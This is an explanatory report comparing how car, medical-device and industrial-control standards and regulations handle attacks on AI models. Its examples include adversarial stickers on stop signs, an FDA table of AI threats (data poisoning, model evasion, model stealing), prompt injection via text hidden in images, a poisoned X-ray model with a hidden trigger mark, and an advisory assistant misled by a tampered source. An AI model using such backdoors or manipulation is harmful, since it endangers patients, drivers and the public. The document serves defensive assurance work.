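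The standard also gives little detail on testing. *Update on ISO SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (2025), from the British vehicle engineering company HORIBA MIRA, calls the standard's requirements for verification and validation "very high-level". Two follow-on documents should help. One introduces cybersecurity assurance levels, which work somewhat like integrity levels and help the maker justify how broad and deep its security work is. The other gives guidance on testing but contains no requirements. In the meantime, one maker could hire specialists to attack its detector for a month while another tests only the network connections, and both might say they follow the standard.

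### A sticker between the documents

The sticker on the stop sign doesn't fit neatly under any of these documents. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, but the camera, the computer and the software all work as built. ISO 21448 excludes deliberate attacks, though the detector's inadequacy would otherwise seem to fall under it. ISO/PAS 8800 extends those two standards, but none of its chapter or annex titles mentions attacks, and its list of related publications on AI safety doesn't include ISO/SAE 21434. Security engineers may see no intrusion to prevent, because nobody has entered the car's network and the camera has sent an accurate picture of a real sign.

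The definitions in ISO/SAE 21434 cover an attack that uses a sticker on a road sign. The standard defines an attack path as a "set of deliberate actions", which doesn't have to include breaking into a system. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit, and a weakness can be a "defect or characteristic" that leads to undesirable behaviour. A model's sensitivity to certain patterns is such a characteristic. But the standard's examples of weaknesses are conventional, such as design flaws, software defects and outdated cryptography, so an analyst who works from them could easily leave out the sticker attack.

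The gap is therefore mostly in method and responsibility. The safety team may regard a sticker placed to fool a detector as a problem for the security team, which may in turn regard the detector's mistakes as a safety problem. Both teams can then complete their documents correctly without anyone testing the detector against an attacker.

Pavlitska and colleagues reviewed nine safety, security and AI documents, including most of the car standards, and concluded that they do not fully cover five limitations of neural networks. The networks can fail on unfamiliar scenes, need too much computing power, be hard to explain, give physically implausible answers and lack robustness, including against adversarial inputs. They found the most comprehensive guidance in ISO/PAS 8800, which recommends robustness tests, redundancy and more varied training data. They add that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448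 explicitly mentions deep neural networks. ISO 21448 does, however, have an annex on machine learning.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, explicitly lists weakness to adversarial inputs as a problem and requires rigorous justification of safety claims, according to Pavlitska and colleagues. ISO/TS 5083 sets out an overall safety framework for automated driving. Its Annex B is titled "Safety and cybersecurity for AI", according to Simkin's *AI and Functional Safety* (2023), so it at least puts the two subjects together. ISO describes the annex as an application of ISO/PAS 8800, which may limit how much it adds on attacks.

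Pavlitska and colleagues propose doing the hazard analysis and the threat analysis together, from the same system description. They judged implausible outputs, such as a pedestrian floating in the air, to be a fairly small danger in the hazard analysis but a larger one in the threat analysis, because an attacker could produce them deliberately. Safety engineers treat a model's slow image processing as a timing problem, but an attacker might make it slower with flickering lights. The risk levels are the researchers' own judgment, unchecked by incident data or outside experts, and they considered only cameras. The comparison is still a good reason for safety and security teams to study the same detector.

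A safety case can also address attacks directly. In the method Chen and colleagues use, the maker writes down "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false. If the claim is that the car stops at stop signs, one defeater is that somebody could put a sticker on the sign. The maker must then answer it with evidence or openly accept the remaining risk. This works only if someone thinks of the defeater, but it at least stops the maker from quietly passing the problem to another team.

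### Approval before sale

UN Regulations 155 and 156 let authorities demand security evidence through type approval, in which a government authority examines a type of vehicle and decides whether the maker may sell it. If the authority approves the type, the maker can build any number of cars of that type. Under a 1958 treaty, countries that apply a UN regulation recognise each other's approvals, so a maker doesn't have to repeat the process in each country.

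Under Regulation 155, the maker needs a certificate for its cyber security management system, the procedures it uses to find, treat and monitor risks. It also needs approval for each type of car. Regulation 156 requires a similar certificate for how the maker handles software updates, which matters for AI because a retrained model usually reaches the car as an update. NCC Group's timeline shows that both regulations became mandatory in the EU for new types of vehicle in July 2022 and for all new vehicles in July 2024.

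The authorities also check each other's work. Before a first approval under Regulation 155, an authority has to share its security information with the others, which have 14 days to comment, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. A proposal described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155 and R156* (2026) would require an authority to refuse approval if a different authority had issued the maker's certificate. That could help, because the officials judging the car would already know the company's procedures. A UN working group is also considering approvals for single components. A supplier of camera units might want one, but an authority approving the unit separately from the car can't see how the car will use its output.

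Regulation 155 relies on the maker's own risk assessment. If that assessment covers an attack, such as stickers meant to fool the model, the authority can ask how the maker dealt with it, but an official has to know enough about AI to notice an attack that was left out. Approval before sale therefore helps more with ordinary security, where officials know what to look for, than with attacks on the model.

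The United States has no type approval for cars. Makers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can test vehicles already on sale, investigate defects and order recalls. Its 2022 guidance on vehicle cybersecurity is voluntary. An American maker's threat analysis may be as good as a European maker's, but no federal official has to read it before the car goes on sale.

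Self-certification makes it easier to fix flaws quickly, because the maker can send out a repair as soon as it is ready. Type approval mainly aims to reduce the number of flaws before cars are sold, but an update that affects something the approval covers may need the authority's agreement first. The difference for buyers may be smaller than it seems, because a company that sells similar cars in both markets has little reason to write separate security software for each.

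### New rules for driverless cars

The UN forum for vehicle rules adopted a regulation on fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. A formal notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months from 30 July 2026 to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect in late January 2027 as Regulation 185. News reports had expected it to take effect in about a month.

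The regulation requires the maker to have an audited safety management system, show that its test methods are credible, and demonstrate that the car poses no unreasonable risk. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that the car must drive at least as well as a competent human. That standard could bring adversarial inputs into the safety case. A competent human stops at a stop sign with a few stickers on it, so a maker whose car drives on would find it hard to claim that it meets the standard. The authority would still need to ask for tests with such signs.

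The maker must also monitor its cars after sale and fit them with a device that records safety-relevant data. If the data includes camera images, investigators may be able to recognise an attack.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a proposed global technical regulation, a parallel text for countries that don't use type approval. It also requires a safety management system, a safety case, and tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads. If the United States adopted it and kept self-certification, manufacturers would have to write the safety case, but authorities might not review it before sale.

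The AI standard is also changing. ISO lists ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision, and on 7 October 2026 it registered two parts of a successor. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) will define terms and concepts, and ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) will contain general requirements. Later parts can deal with particular methods such as machine learning. Both projects are at an early stage, so the finished standards are probably years away. Their stated scope is unwanted behaviour "due to AI errors" and doesn't mention attacks. The committee could close part of this gap by defining an AI error in Part 1 to include a mistake that somebody caused on purpose.

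## How is AI in medical devices assured against attack?

A company that wants to sell a connected medical device in the United States must first submit its security work to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for review. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required this since 29 March 2023. An American carmaker, by contrast, can put a car on sale without showing its threat analysis to any federal official.

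One example is software that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. The hospital's X-ray machine sends each image over the network, and the software moves suspicious ones to the front of the radiologist's queue. If an attacker makes the model miss a collapsed lung, the image stays in its normal place in the queue and the patient waits longer for a diagnosis.

### What the maker must submit

Section 524B (*Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* in the U.S. Code) applies to any "cyber device", meaning one that contains software, can connect to the internet, and has technical features that an attacker might exploit. Under FDA's main guidance on the subject, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), a USB port or Bluetooth radio is enough to meet the internet condition, even if the maker never intended the device to go online. The section doesn't mention AI, but it covers the X-ray software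 like any other connected device.

The maker must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale. The plan must include coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which is a procedure for handling flaws that outside researchers report and for telling users about them. The maker must also release fixes, on a regular schedule it can justify for known unacceptable vulnerabilities and as soon as possible for critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks.

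To reduce the number of flaws, the maker needs development processes that give "reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems are secure. The FDA counts the maker's update servers among the related systems, while the car standard ISO/SAE 21434 leaves them out of scope.

Finally, the maker must provide a software bill of materials, a list of the software components in the device, including those the maker bought or downloaded free. If someone finds a flaw in a widely used free library for opening image files, a maker with an accurate list can check within minutes which of its products contain that library. The FDA also recommends that makers state when support for each component ends and share the list with hospitals, which can then check their own devices.

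The list is less useful for the model itself. It can include the library that runs the model, but public vulnerability catalogues rarely cover flaws in one company's trained weights. The law also doesn't specify whether a pre-trained model counts as a software component.

### What the FDA can refuse

Most AI devices reach the American market through a procedure called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* explains that the agency puts an application on hold if its cybersecurity section lacks accurate answers or the relevant attachments. This screening mainly catches missing documents.

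Reviewers then look at the content, and they can turn a device down for poor security alone. In an FDA example, alarm software for a nursing station lacks the encryption to resist a recently discovered threat. Reviewers may ask for more test data. If the data are inadequate, they would probably decide that the software isn't equivalent to the earlier product, because nurses depend on accurate alarms.

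The FDA can also act after a device is sold. A maker that neglects its security processes or fails to provide the required repairs commits a prohibited act under federal law. Reviewers of 510(k) applications don't generally check whether a company follows its own quality procedures, so inspectors do this. The engineering consultancy Exponent (2026) reports that the FDA's inspection manual has included a section on cybersecurity since 2 February 2026.

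### The evidence the FDA recommends

The FDA reissued its security guidance on 3 February 2026, replacing a version from June 2025. The agency updated the references to match its new quality management rule, which incorporates the international standard ISO 13485 (Al-Faruque, *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR*, 2026). It used a procedure meant for minor changes (DLA Piper, *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance*, 2026). The guidance isn't binding, and a maker can choose another method that satisfies the law.

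The guidance recommends a threat model that assumes an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter, drop or resend data. For the X-ray software, the attacker could edit an image, delete it, or resend an earlier image of a healthy patient under another patient's name. The maker could have the X-ray machine sign each image along with the patient's details and the time. Signing could also protect surgical video like that in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but it would not reveal changes made to a scan before it reached the hospital.

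The FDA accepts that nobody can calculate the chance of an attack from past incidents. It therefore recommends a security assessment, separate from the safety assessment, of how easily someone could exploit each flaw. This can change the decision about whether to accept a fault. Suppose the X-ray software crashes on one image in a million because of an unusual file header. Safety engineers might accept that, but an attacker who learns about the header can use it to crash the software repeatedly.

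Makers should also describe how the device would withstand an attack that harms many patients at once. The FDA's example is a ward where all the bedside monitors restart together and there aren't enough staff to watch every patient. This addresses a weakness in the car industry's threat analysis, which can give one fatal crash and 100,000 of them the same impact rating.

The guidance recommends sending the device malformed inputs, scanning it for known vulnerabilities, looking for built-in passwords, and hiring people to try to break in. Those testers should report how long they spent, what methods they used and how independent they were of the developers. All of these tests suit ordinary software flaws. A tester could treat an X-ray altered to fool the model as an "unexpected input", but the list of tests doesn't mention such images.

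### Seven threats to the model

A separate FDA draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025), deals with attacks on AI more directly. It lists seven risks that an attacker could cause or exploit. The examples in the right-hand column illustrate these risks for the X-ray software.

| Threat | What the attacker does | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Adds false or altered examples to the training data | The model learns to miss collapsed lungs in images with a certain mark |
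| Model evasion | Alters an image so that the model misreads it | A patient who needs urgent treatment stays at the back of the queue |
| Model inversion or stealing | Works out private details from the model, or copies it | The attacker practises on the copy until an altered image works |
| Data leakage | Gains access to training data or patients' images | Strangers learn a patient's diagnosis |
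| Overfitting | Makes the model fit its training data too closely | The model fails on patients unlike those in the training data |
| Model bias | Manipulates training data so that errors fall on one group | The model misses more collapsed lungs in women than in men |
| Performance drift | Changes the kind of data the model receives | Misses increase slowly and nobody notices |

The seven overlap. Poisoning can cause bias and drift, but both also occur without an attacker, as does overfitting. Besides any commercial harm, stealing a model can make evasion much easier, because the attacker can then design altered images for that exact model. Wang and colleagues couldn't do this with their stickers for production cars.

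The FDA also recommends monitoring a model's performance after the device is sold, which can reveal a gradual decline, whatever the cause. Monitoring is less likely to reveal an attack on a single patient, because one extra error barely changes the average. The agency doesn't generally require a monitoring plan for 510(k) devices.

The list doesn't name prompt injection, but its description of evasion is broad enough to include it. Prompt injection through text hidden in images worked on all four models that Clusmann and colleagues tested. The FDA is separately considering models that generate text or images, and in August FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to assess and monitor devices that contain them.

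The draft is still not final, so makers have no duty to follow it. They can't ignore the threats in it, though, because reviewers who want "reasonable assurance" that a device is secure can already ask about poisoned training data. An earlier FDA list of planned guidance made finishing the draft a second-tier priority. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency has now made it a top priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

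| Item | Status in the United States |
|---|---|
| Plan for vulnerabilities, repairs and software bill of materials | Binding for cyber devices |
| Quality management under ISO 13485 | Binding for device makers, with some exceptions |
| Threat model, break-in tests and analysis of harm to many patients | Recommended |
| Specific advice on the seven AI threats | Draft recommendation |
| Predetermined change control plan | Optional |

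### Retraining the X-ray model

Suppose a hospital buys a new brand of portable X-ray machine, and the AI model that reads the images misses more collapsed lungs in those from the new machines. The model's maker wants to retrain it. A change that could significantly affect safety normally needs a new application, which may take months to review.

A predetermined change control plan can avoid that delay. The maker describes future changes in an application and, once the FDA has authorised the plan, can make them without applying again for each one. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that changes outside the plan can still require a new application. The FDA issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025.

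The plan describes the changes, sets out how the maker will carry out and test them, and assesses their risks and benefits. For the X-ray software, it might allow retraining on images from new machines as long as the model's design and medical purpose stay the same. It might also require the new version to find at least 90% of collapsed lungs and wrongly flag at most 10% of other images. With these invented figures, one retraining could go as follows.

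1. **Check the plan.** The maker confirms that the plan covers images from the new machines. Teaching the model to find broken ribs as well would give it a new medical purpose and need a new application.
2. **Collect the images.** Five hospitals supply 10,000 X-rays. The maker records where each came from and stores a cryptographic hash of it, which will reveal any later change. Because a hash can't show whether somebody altered an image before it arrived, two radiologists label each image independently, and the maker investigates any hospital whose images produce unusually many disagreements.
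3. **Train the model.** Engineers start from the approved version, after checking its signature, and work on a computer that few people can access. They update the software bill of materials if they change a library.
4. **Test its accuracy.** The maker uses 2,000 images from hospitals that supplied no training data. The model finds 188 of 200 collapsed lungs, or 94%, and wrongly flags 144 of the other 1,800 images, or 8%. It passes both thresholds.
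5. **Test it against attacks.** Testers alter images to cause misses, add marks that might trigger hidden behaviour, and send damaged files.
6. **Release it.** The maker signs the new version and sends it to two hospitals before the rest. It keeps the old version in case something goes wrong.

The fifth step is the easiest to leave out. Suppose a poisoned model misses collapsed lungs whenever a small mark appears in the corner of the image. If none of the 2,000 test images has that mark, the model still scores 94%. Testers may not find the flaw because they don't know which mark to try. Controlling who can supply or relabel images is therefore at least as important as testing the finished model.

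The sixth step creates a risk of its own, because an attacker can reinstall a version with a known flaw if the device accepts any older version with a valid signature. The maker should require fresh authorisation before a device goes back to an earlier version. Staff also need to know which version each hospital has. RAPS (2024), a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the FDA added a section on version control when it first finalised its guidance on these plans.

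Blue Goat Cyber, a device security company, recommends similar protection against poisoning. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* points to AAMI CR515:2025 for choosing which attacks to test. That document gives detailed advice on threat modelling for machine-learning devices.

A change plan could considerably speed up repairs to a model, which matters because ordinary patches rarely fix a model's weaknesses. A maker could include retraining against newly discovered attacks among the planned changes. But if the plan contains only accuracy thresholds, the maker can satisfy it without running any attack tests.

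The security guidance has a related gap for changes that do need a new application. The FDA requires less security paperwork for changes unlikely to affect cybersecurity, and it lists among them algorithm changes that don't alter the software's structure or connections. Retraining seems to fit that description, yet it gives an attacker a new chance to poison the model. Reviewers can still raise known security concerns about any change, which partly closes the gap, but the agency would do well to treat retraining separately when it finishes the AI guidance.

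### Europe and IEC 81001-5-1

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, also treats security as part of safety. Makers must develop software in line with the state of the art, including in information security. They must state what hardware, network and security measures a hospital needs to run it. Software that helps diagnose disease generally needs approval from a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess devices.

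The American law is more explicit about what happens after a flaw comes to light. The EU regulation requires makers to monitor their devices and report serious incidents, but doesn't specifically require a software bill of materials or a procedure for handling researchers' reports. European guidance covers security in more detail but isn't binding. A good notified body may therefore ask for much the same evidence as the FDA, but if it doesn't, the maker has fewer specific duties. The regulation doesn't mention poisoned data or adversarial inputs either, and whether the AI Act's rules on them will apply directly to devices is still in dispute.

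A maker that sells in both the American and European markets can reuse much of its work. NSF, a certification organisation, thinks companies already using ISO 13485 will benefit from the closer match between American and European expectations. For security, makers can also use IEC 81001-5-1, an international standard for developing and maintaining secure health software. The FDA names this standard as one possible development framework and says it may meet part of the testing recommendations.

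IEC 81001-5-1 covers the maker's activities, such as analysing threats, testing security and handling reports of flaws. It doesn't set a minimum resistance to attack for an AI model, so a company could follow it and still sell X-ray software that a slightly altered image can fool.

### Older devices and similar ones

Section 524B doesn't apply to applications that the FDA received before 29 March 2023. Hospitals keep expensive equipment for many years, so a lot of older devices will remain in use. The FDA can still act against an older device under its general powers over safety. If the maker changes the device in a way that needs a new application, Section 524B applies to that application. This gradually brings more older devices under Section 524B, but it could give makers a reason to postpone improving them.

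Older equipment can also make new software less secure. The X-ray software can check signatures on images only if the X-ray machine can sign them. A hospital with a ten-year-old machine may have to accept unsigned images or buy extra equipment to protect the connection.

The 510(k) procedure has a different weakness, because it compares a new device with an earlier one. The FDA looks for new risks, and in the nursing alarm example it could demand better security than the earlier product had. But if a new X-ray model and its predecessor are equally easy to fool with altered images, the vulnerability isn't new, and the comparison alone gives reviewers little reason to object. They can still ask for reasonable assurance of security under Section 524B, but they need to know about the attack, and they must decide how much resistance is enough, since neither the law nor the guidance sets a number.

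### What depends on the hospital

The maker cannot control all of the protection. In 2020, a ransomware attack on a German hospital forced patients to go elsewhere. Such an attack could leave the X-ray software undamaged but useless, because it would receive no images.

Hospitals also affect how quickly patches take effect. Section 524B requires manufacturers to make patches available, but it doesn't require hospitals to install them. Suppose a manufacturer takes 30 days to write a patch and the average hospital takes another 200 to install it. Halving the manufacturer's time would cut the 230-day total by about 7%, while halving the hospitals' time would cut it by about 43%. The FDA recommends that manufacturers track both delays, although they may have only partial data on when hospitals install patches.

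A hospital may keep using a device after its maker stops providing patches. The FDA recommends that makers tell users in advance when support will end and have a process for transferring the risk to them. The warning gives a hospital time to replace the device or isolate it from the network. AI software that needs a constant supply of images is harder to isolate, and a hospital that can't afford a replacement may leave it connected.

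## How is AI in machinery and industrial control assured against attack?

The owner of an industrial plant has even more influence over its security than a hospital has over a medical device's, because each plant combines equipment from many suppliers in its own way. The main security standards for such plants, the IEC 62443 series, therefore have suppliers develop secure products, integrators assemble them, and maintenance firms look after them. The owner remains accountable for the risk, according to *Security Lifecycles in the ISA/IEC 62443 Series* (2020), a guide from the industry alliance ISAGCA.

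One example is a waterworks that adds chlorine to drinking water. A sensor measures the chlorine, and a controller adjusts a pump to keep the level near a target that an operator sets. Too little chlorine leaves germs alive, and too much can make people ill. All figures given below for this waterworks are invented.

### Zones and conduits

The owner starts by listing what belongs to the control system and estimating how much harm an attack could do. Next, the owner divides the system into zones, which are groups of equipment that need similar security. Communication between zones goes through conduits, which the part on risk assessment defines as groups of channels that share security requirements (ISA, 2020). The owner then sets a security target for each zone and conduit.

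The waterworks might have one zone for its office computers, another for the control room and controllers, and a third for a separate device that cuts off the pump if the chlorine gets too high. The strongest protection belongs at the boundaries between zones. *Cybersecurity in Power Grids* (2026) explains that this stops someone who has broken into the office network from easily moving on to a control room. Zones mainly limit the harm a flaw can cause, without removing the flaw itself.

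### Four levels of attacker

Performance levels for machinery limit how often a part may fail by chance. IEC 62443 instead defines four security levels, each by the attacker that the protection should withstand.

| Level | Attacker | Example at the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone who breaks the rules casually or by accident | An employee plugs in an infected memory stick |
| 2 | Simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation | A stranger tries passwords from a published list |
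| 3 | Sophisticated means, moderate resources and motivation, and knowledge of industrial control | A criminal gang studies this make of controller |
| 4 | As level 3, but with extensive resources and high motivation | A foreign state spends a year preparing |

This avoids having to guess the probability of an attack, but the owner still has to judge which attackers are likely. With AI tools, an attacker the owner rated level 2 a few years ago may now have some level 3 capabilities. However, *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of 226 sources on frontier AI and critical infrastructure, notes that attacks on industrial equipment still depend on knowledge of the particular site.

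A zone's owner can set a different level for each of IEC's seven groups of requirements, which include authentication, system integrity and data confidentiality. The waterworks might need level 3 for authentication but only level 1 for confidentiality, because its chlorine readings are not very sensitive.

The standards also use these levels in three ways. The target level is how much protection the owner thinks a zone needs. The capability level is how much a properly configured product can provide without extra measures (Dragos' *Understanding ISA/IEC 62443*). The achieved level is how much the installed system actually provides, and it must at least equal the target (Microchip's *The ISA/IEC 62443 Approach to Security*).

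Suppose the target is level 3 and the owner buys a controller capable of level 3. If the installer leaves the factory password in place, the achieved level will be lower. The owner can't detect that mistake from the controller's certificate. Researchers have also found flaws in certified controllers themselves.

### A model that advises the operator

In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries published voluntary advice on AI in operational technology, meaning the computers that control physical equipment. The US agency CISA and its Australian counterpart led the work. The advice, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), treats a model that only makes recommendations very differently from one that controls equipment.

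Suppose the waterworks buys a model that uses the weather and demand to predict how much chlorine the water will need, and shows the operator a recommended target. CISA advises plants to send data out to such a model without giving it permanent access to the control network. The owner could put the model in its own zone and let data flow only towards it. An intruder who took over the model's computer could then display false advice but couldn't command the pump.

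False advice can still cause harm. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical assistant that looks things up in manuals and incident reports for electricity grid staff. An attacker alters one of these sources, and the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action. A tired operator with little time accepts it. A conduit wouldn't block the operator's command, because it comes from an authorised person.

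Human approval therefore protects the plant only if the operator can check the advice independently. At the waterworks, the operator could test a water sample by hand. CISA suggests training staff to compare a model's output with other sensor readings or with what they can see and hear. It also warns that people who rely on AI may lose the skills to run the plant without it.

Operators are less likely to do this checking when false alarms are frequent. If a model checks the readings once a minute and wrongly raises an alarm in 0.1% of checks, the operator will get about 526 false alarms a year, or ten a week. If real tampering sets off a single alarm among them, the operator may well dismiss it too. CISA therefore tells owners to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real events.

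### A model that changes the settings

If the owner lets the model set the chlorine target itself, the conduit has to carry commands into the control zone, and the model's computer becomes part of the control system. That computer's target security levels should then rise, as in this illustration.

| Group of requirements | Question for the waterworks | Model advises | Model sets the target |
|---|---|---|---|
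| Identification and authentication | Does the command really come from the model? | 2 | 3 |
| Use control | What may the model change? | 1 | 3 |
| System integrity | Has anyone altered the model or its software? | 2 | 3 |
| Data confidentiality | Who can read the data? | 1 | 1 |
| Restricted data flow | What can pass between the zones? | 2 | 3 |
| Timely response to events | How soon will staff learn of an attack? | 1 | 3 |
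| Resource availability | What happens if the model stops? | 1 | 2 |

Availability rises only to level 2 because the ordinary controller can take over with a fixed target. Without that fallback, it should probably be level 3 as well.

Use control is the most important change. *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (2026) explains that even a user who has proved their identity should be able to give only certain commands. For example, the controller could accept a chlorine target from the model only if it is between 0.4 and 1.0 milligrams per litre and differs from the previous hour's by at most 0.1. It could also refuse to let the model change the alarm limits or the controller's program.

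Only someone who understands water treatment can say that 0.4 is safe and 0.2 is not. A security level such as level 3 describes how capable an attacker the engineer should expect, but it doesn't supply those numbers. Here knowledge of the industry directly limits what an attacker can do, though an attacker could still hold the chlorine at 0.4 on the hottest days, when the water needs more.

The seven groups of requirements also aren't specific to trained models. If someone dips the chlorine sensor into a bucket of clean water, its readings still arrive from the right device through the right conduit, and the model raises the dose. A model trained on poisoned data can also pass an integrity check. The owner needs a second sensor to guard against misleading readings, and evidence about the training data to guard against poisoning.

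CISA recommends caution with models that control equipment, because a problem can get worse before anyone notices. It advises owners to build in points where a person can intervene, to record the model's actions under its own identity, and to return to ordinary automation or manual control if the model's performance drops too far. It also says that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

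Another possibility is to let AI write the control program but not run the equipment. *From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a language model wrote a program from a written description of a sorting line and installed it without human help. Three coloured lights stood in for the motor, the sensor and the robot arm. Liu and colleagues point out that fixed logic still controls the equipment, which makes its behaviour predictable. But the program can still be wrong, and an attacker who changes the written description can change the program. A plant could reduce this risk by having an engineer review each program before installation, which was not done in the demonstration.

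### What the Machinery Regulation requires

IEC 62443 is voluntary unless a law or a contract requires it. From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation will bind makers of machines such as the driverless truck.

Its section on "protection against corruption" covers accidental and deliberate changes to software and data. Connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, must not create a hazard. The maker must identify the software and data that safety depends on and protect them adequately. The machine must also record evidence of any intervention in its software, which would help investigators who suspect an attack.

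These rules clearly apply to the truck's radio link, update channel and stored model file. They apply less clearly to a printed pattern that hides a worker from the camera, because the pattern leaves the software and data intact. A separate requirement fits this attack better. Control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that would lead to a hazard, as far as the circumstances and risks call for it. The Regulation doesn't specify how many patterns a maker should try, so the details will have to come from standards or the rules the Commission must write to replace the AI Act's requirements for machinery.

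The Regulation also requires that machines with "self-evolving behaviour" stay within their defined task and movement space, and that people can always correct them. A truck that keeps learning at work needs such limits because it might learn to brake later if workers always jump out of its way, and an attacker could deliberately teach it to do the same.

### When an outside body must assess the machine

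In Europe, makers of some safety components must have them assessed by a notified body, the kind of outside assessor that also approves medical devices. These components include those with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", but researchers disagree about what this phrase means.

Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025), in *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications*, think the Regulation's term "self-evolving behaviour" covers only systems that continue to learn after sale. Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, point out that the Regulation doesn't define the term, and they treat safety components that use machine learning as needing an outside assessment in general. The narrower reading seems more natural, because "self-evolving" would add little if it described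 every trained model.

A fixed model may still need an outside assessor. A second list in the Regulation covers protective devices that detect people. For these, the need for an outside assessor depends on whether the maker can follow a harmonised standard, which is an official European standard that gives makers a recognised way to comply with the law.

| Safety component | Outside assessment on the narrower reading |
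|---|---|
| A person detector that keeps learning in use | Required |
| A person detector with a fixed model, where no harmonised standard covers it | Required |
| A person detector with a fixed model that follows a suitable harmonised standard | Not required |

A new standard could therefore give the truck's maker clearer tests while removing the independent reviewer. The effect on security will depend on whether the standard covers attacks. The distinction between fixed and learning models is also more useful for dealing with accidents than with attacks. A model that keeps learning can drift, and an attacker can poison it during use, but a printed pattern can fool a fixed model as easily as a learning one.

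Locherer and colleagues describe three routes for a maker that does need an outside body. The body can examine a sample of the product, assess the maker's quality system, or examine each machine individually. They also pass on a warning that too few bodies may be qualified to assess AI in safety components.

### Standards for AI in safety functions

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) is the document most likely to guide those assessors. It covers three uses of AI. A model can perform a safety function, as when the truck's camera triggers the brakes. AI can control a machine while ordinary safety equipment guards it, as when a separate circuit limits the truck's speed. Engineers can also use AI to design a safety function.

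TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives information and sets no requirements. A planned series, TS 22440, should fill that gap with one part each for requirements, guidance and examples. The series was still unfinished in spring 2026, when comments on a draft of the examples closed on 11 April (ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*). The German standards body DIN lists the requirements part as a project in *Artificial intelligence*, and that part is meant for use alongside existing safety standards.

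Little of this work concerns security. ISO/IEC says the part with examples includes "general considerations on how security threats can affect safety". The joint working group brings together committees on AI and functional safety, and its published description doesn't mention security specialists. A maker may learn from the series that attackers matter, but not how to test a detector against them.

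Machine makers also have less experience than carmakers with safety cases, which could record how they dealt with an attack. Wolny and colleagues say safety cases are rare in the machinery industry and know of no detailed example for a machine with AI. They still recommend safety cases, but acknowledge that the evidence for their value is weak.

Locherer and colleagues suggest keeping such a case up to date with indicators that show when one of its claims is no longer true. For a person detector, the indicator might be five misses in a row. Someone wearing an adversarial pattern could cause those misses, so the indicator might reveal an attack as well as a fault. Like other checks for missed people, it needs a second channel, such as the truck's laser scanner.

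### What plants use, and what they lack

Most AI in industrial control still seems to play a supporting role. CISA describes predictive models used to find failing equipment or check quality, while language models are typically used on the business side. Some newer controllers run small trained models, for example to detect anomalies. Liu and colleagues (October 2026) also describe most industrial AI as an addition to conventional control.

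This is starting to change. Dragos' *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (2026) reports early deployments of AI agents that make decisions in fields such as solar power, wind power and mining. The paper gives no numbers, and Dragos has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells security for industrial plants.

Thapa and colleagues, who also don't count deployments, conclude that operators of critical infrastructure are adopting generative AI and agents faster than methods for assuring them are maturing. Some employees also use chatbots that their employer hasn't approved, for example to troubleshoot equipment, and an owner can't put a model in the right zone without knowing it is in use.

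Of the review's 226 sources, 157 deal with what AI lets attackers and defenders do, but only 23 with how a failure spreads from one system to another. These counts reflect what researchers write about, which may differ from where the danger lies. The shortage of research on spread still matters for IEC 62443, because its zones are meant to limit that spread. The review also concentrates on large general-purpose models, so its conclusions may not apply to a small model that predicts when a pump will fail.

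One of the review's most useful proposals is to measure the time from the start of an attack until staff contain it. Researchers more often report a detector's accuracy or speed. Suppose a detector at the waterworks notices false readings in two seconds, but the operator needs ten minutes to confirm the problem and another twenty to get the pump under manual control. Making the detector twice as fast would save one second out of half an hour. A clearer alarm, or permission to switch to manual control without a manager's approval, could save much more.

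Thapa and colleagues also want owners to be able to trace where a model came from and quickly restore an earlier version. Tools for listing the components of AI systems are still immature, and suppliers often give plants little access to the model or its training data.

### Repairing a plant that seldom stops

Even an owner who knows about a flaw may have to wait to fix it. Suppose the waterworks can stop its chlorine pump for maintenance only once a year. A patch that arrives on a random day will wait six months on average, even if the supplier wrote it in a week. Some old controllers can't run the new software at all.

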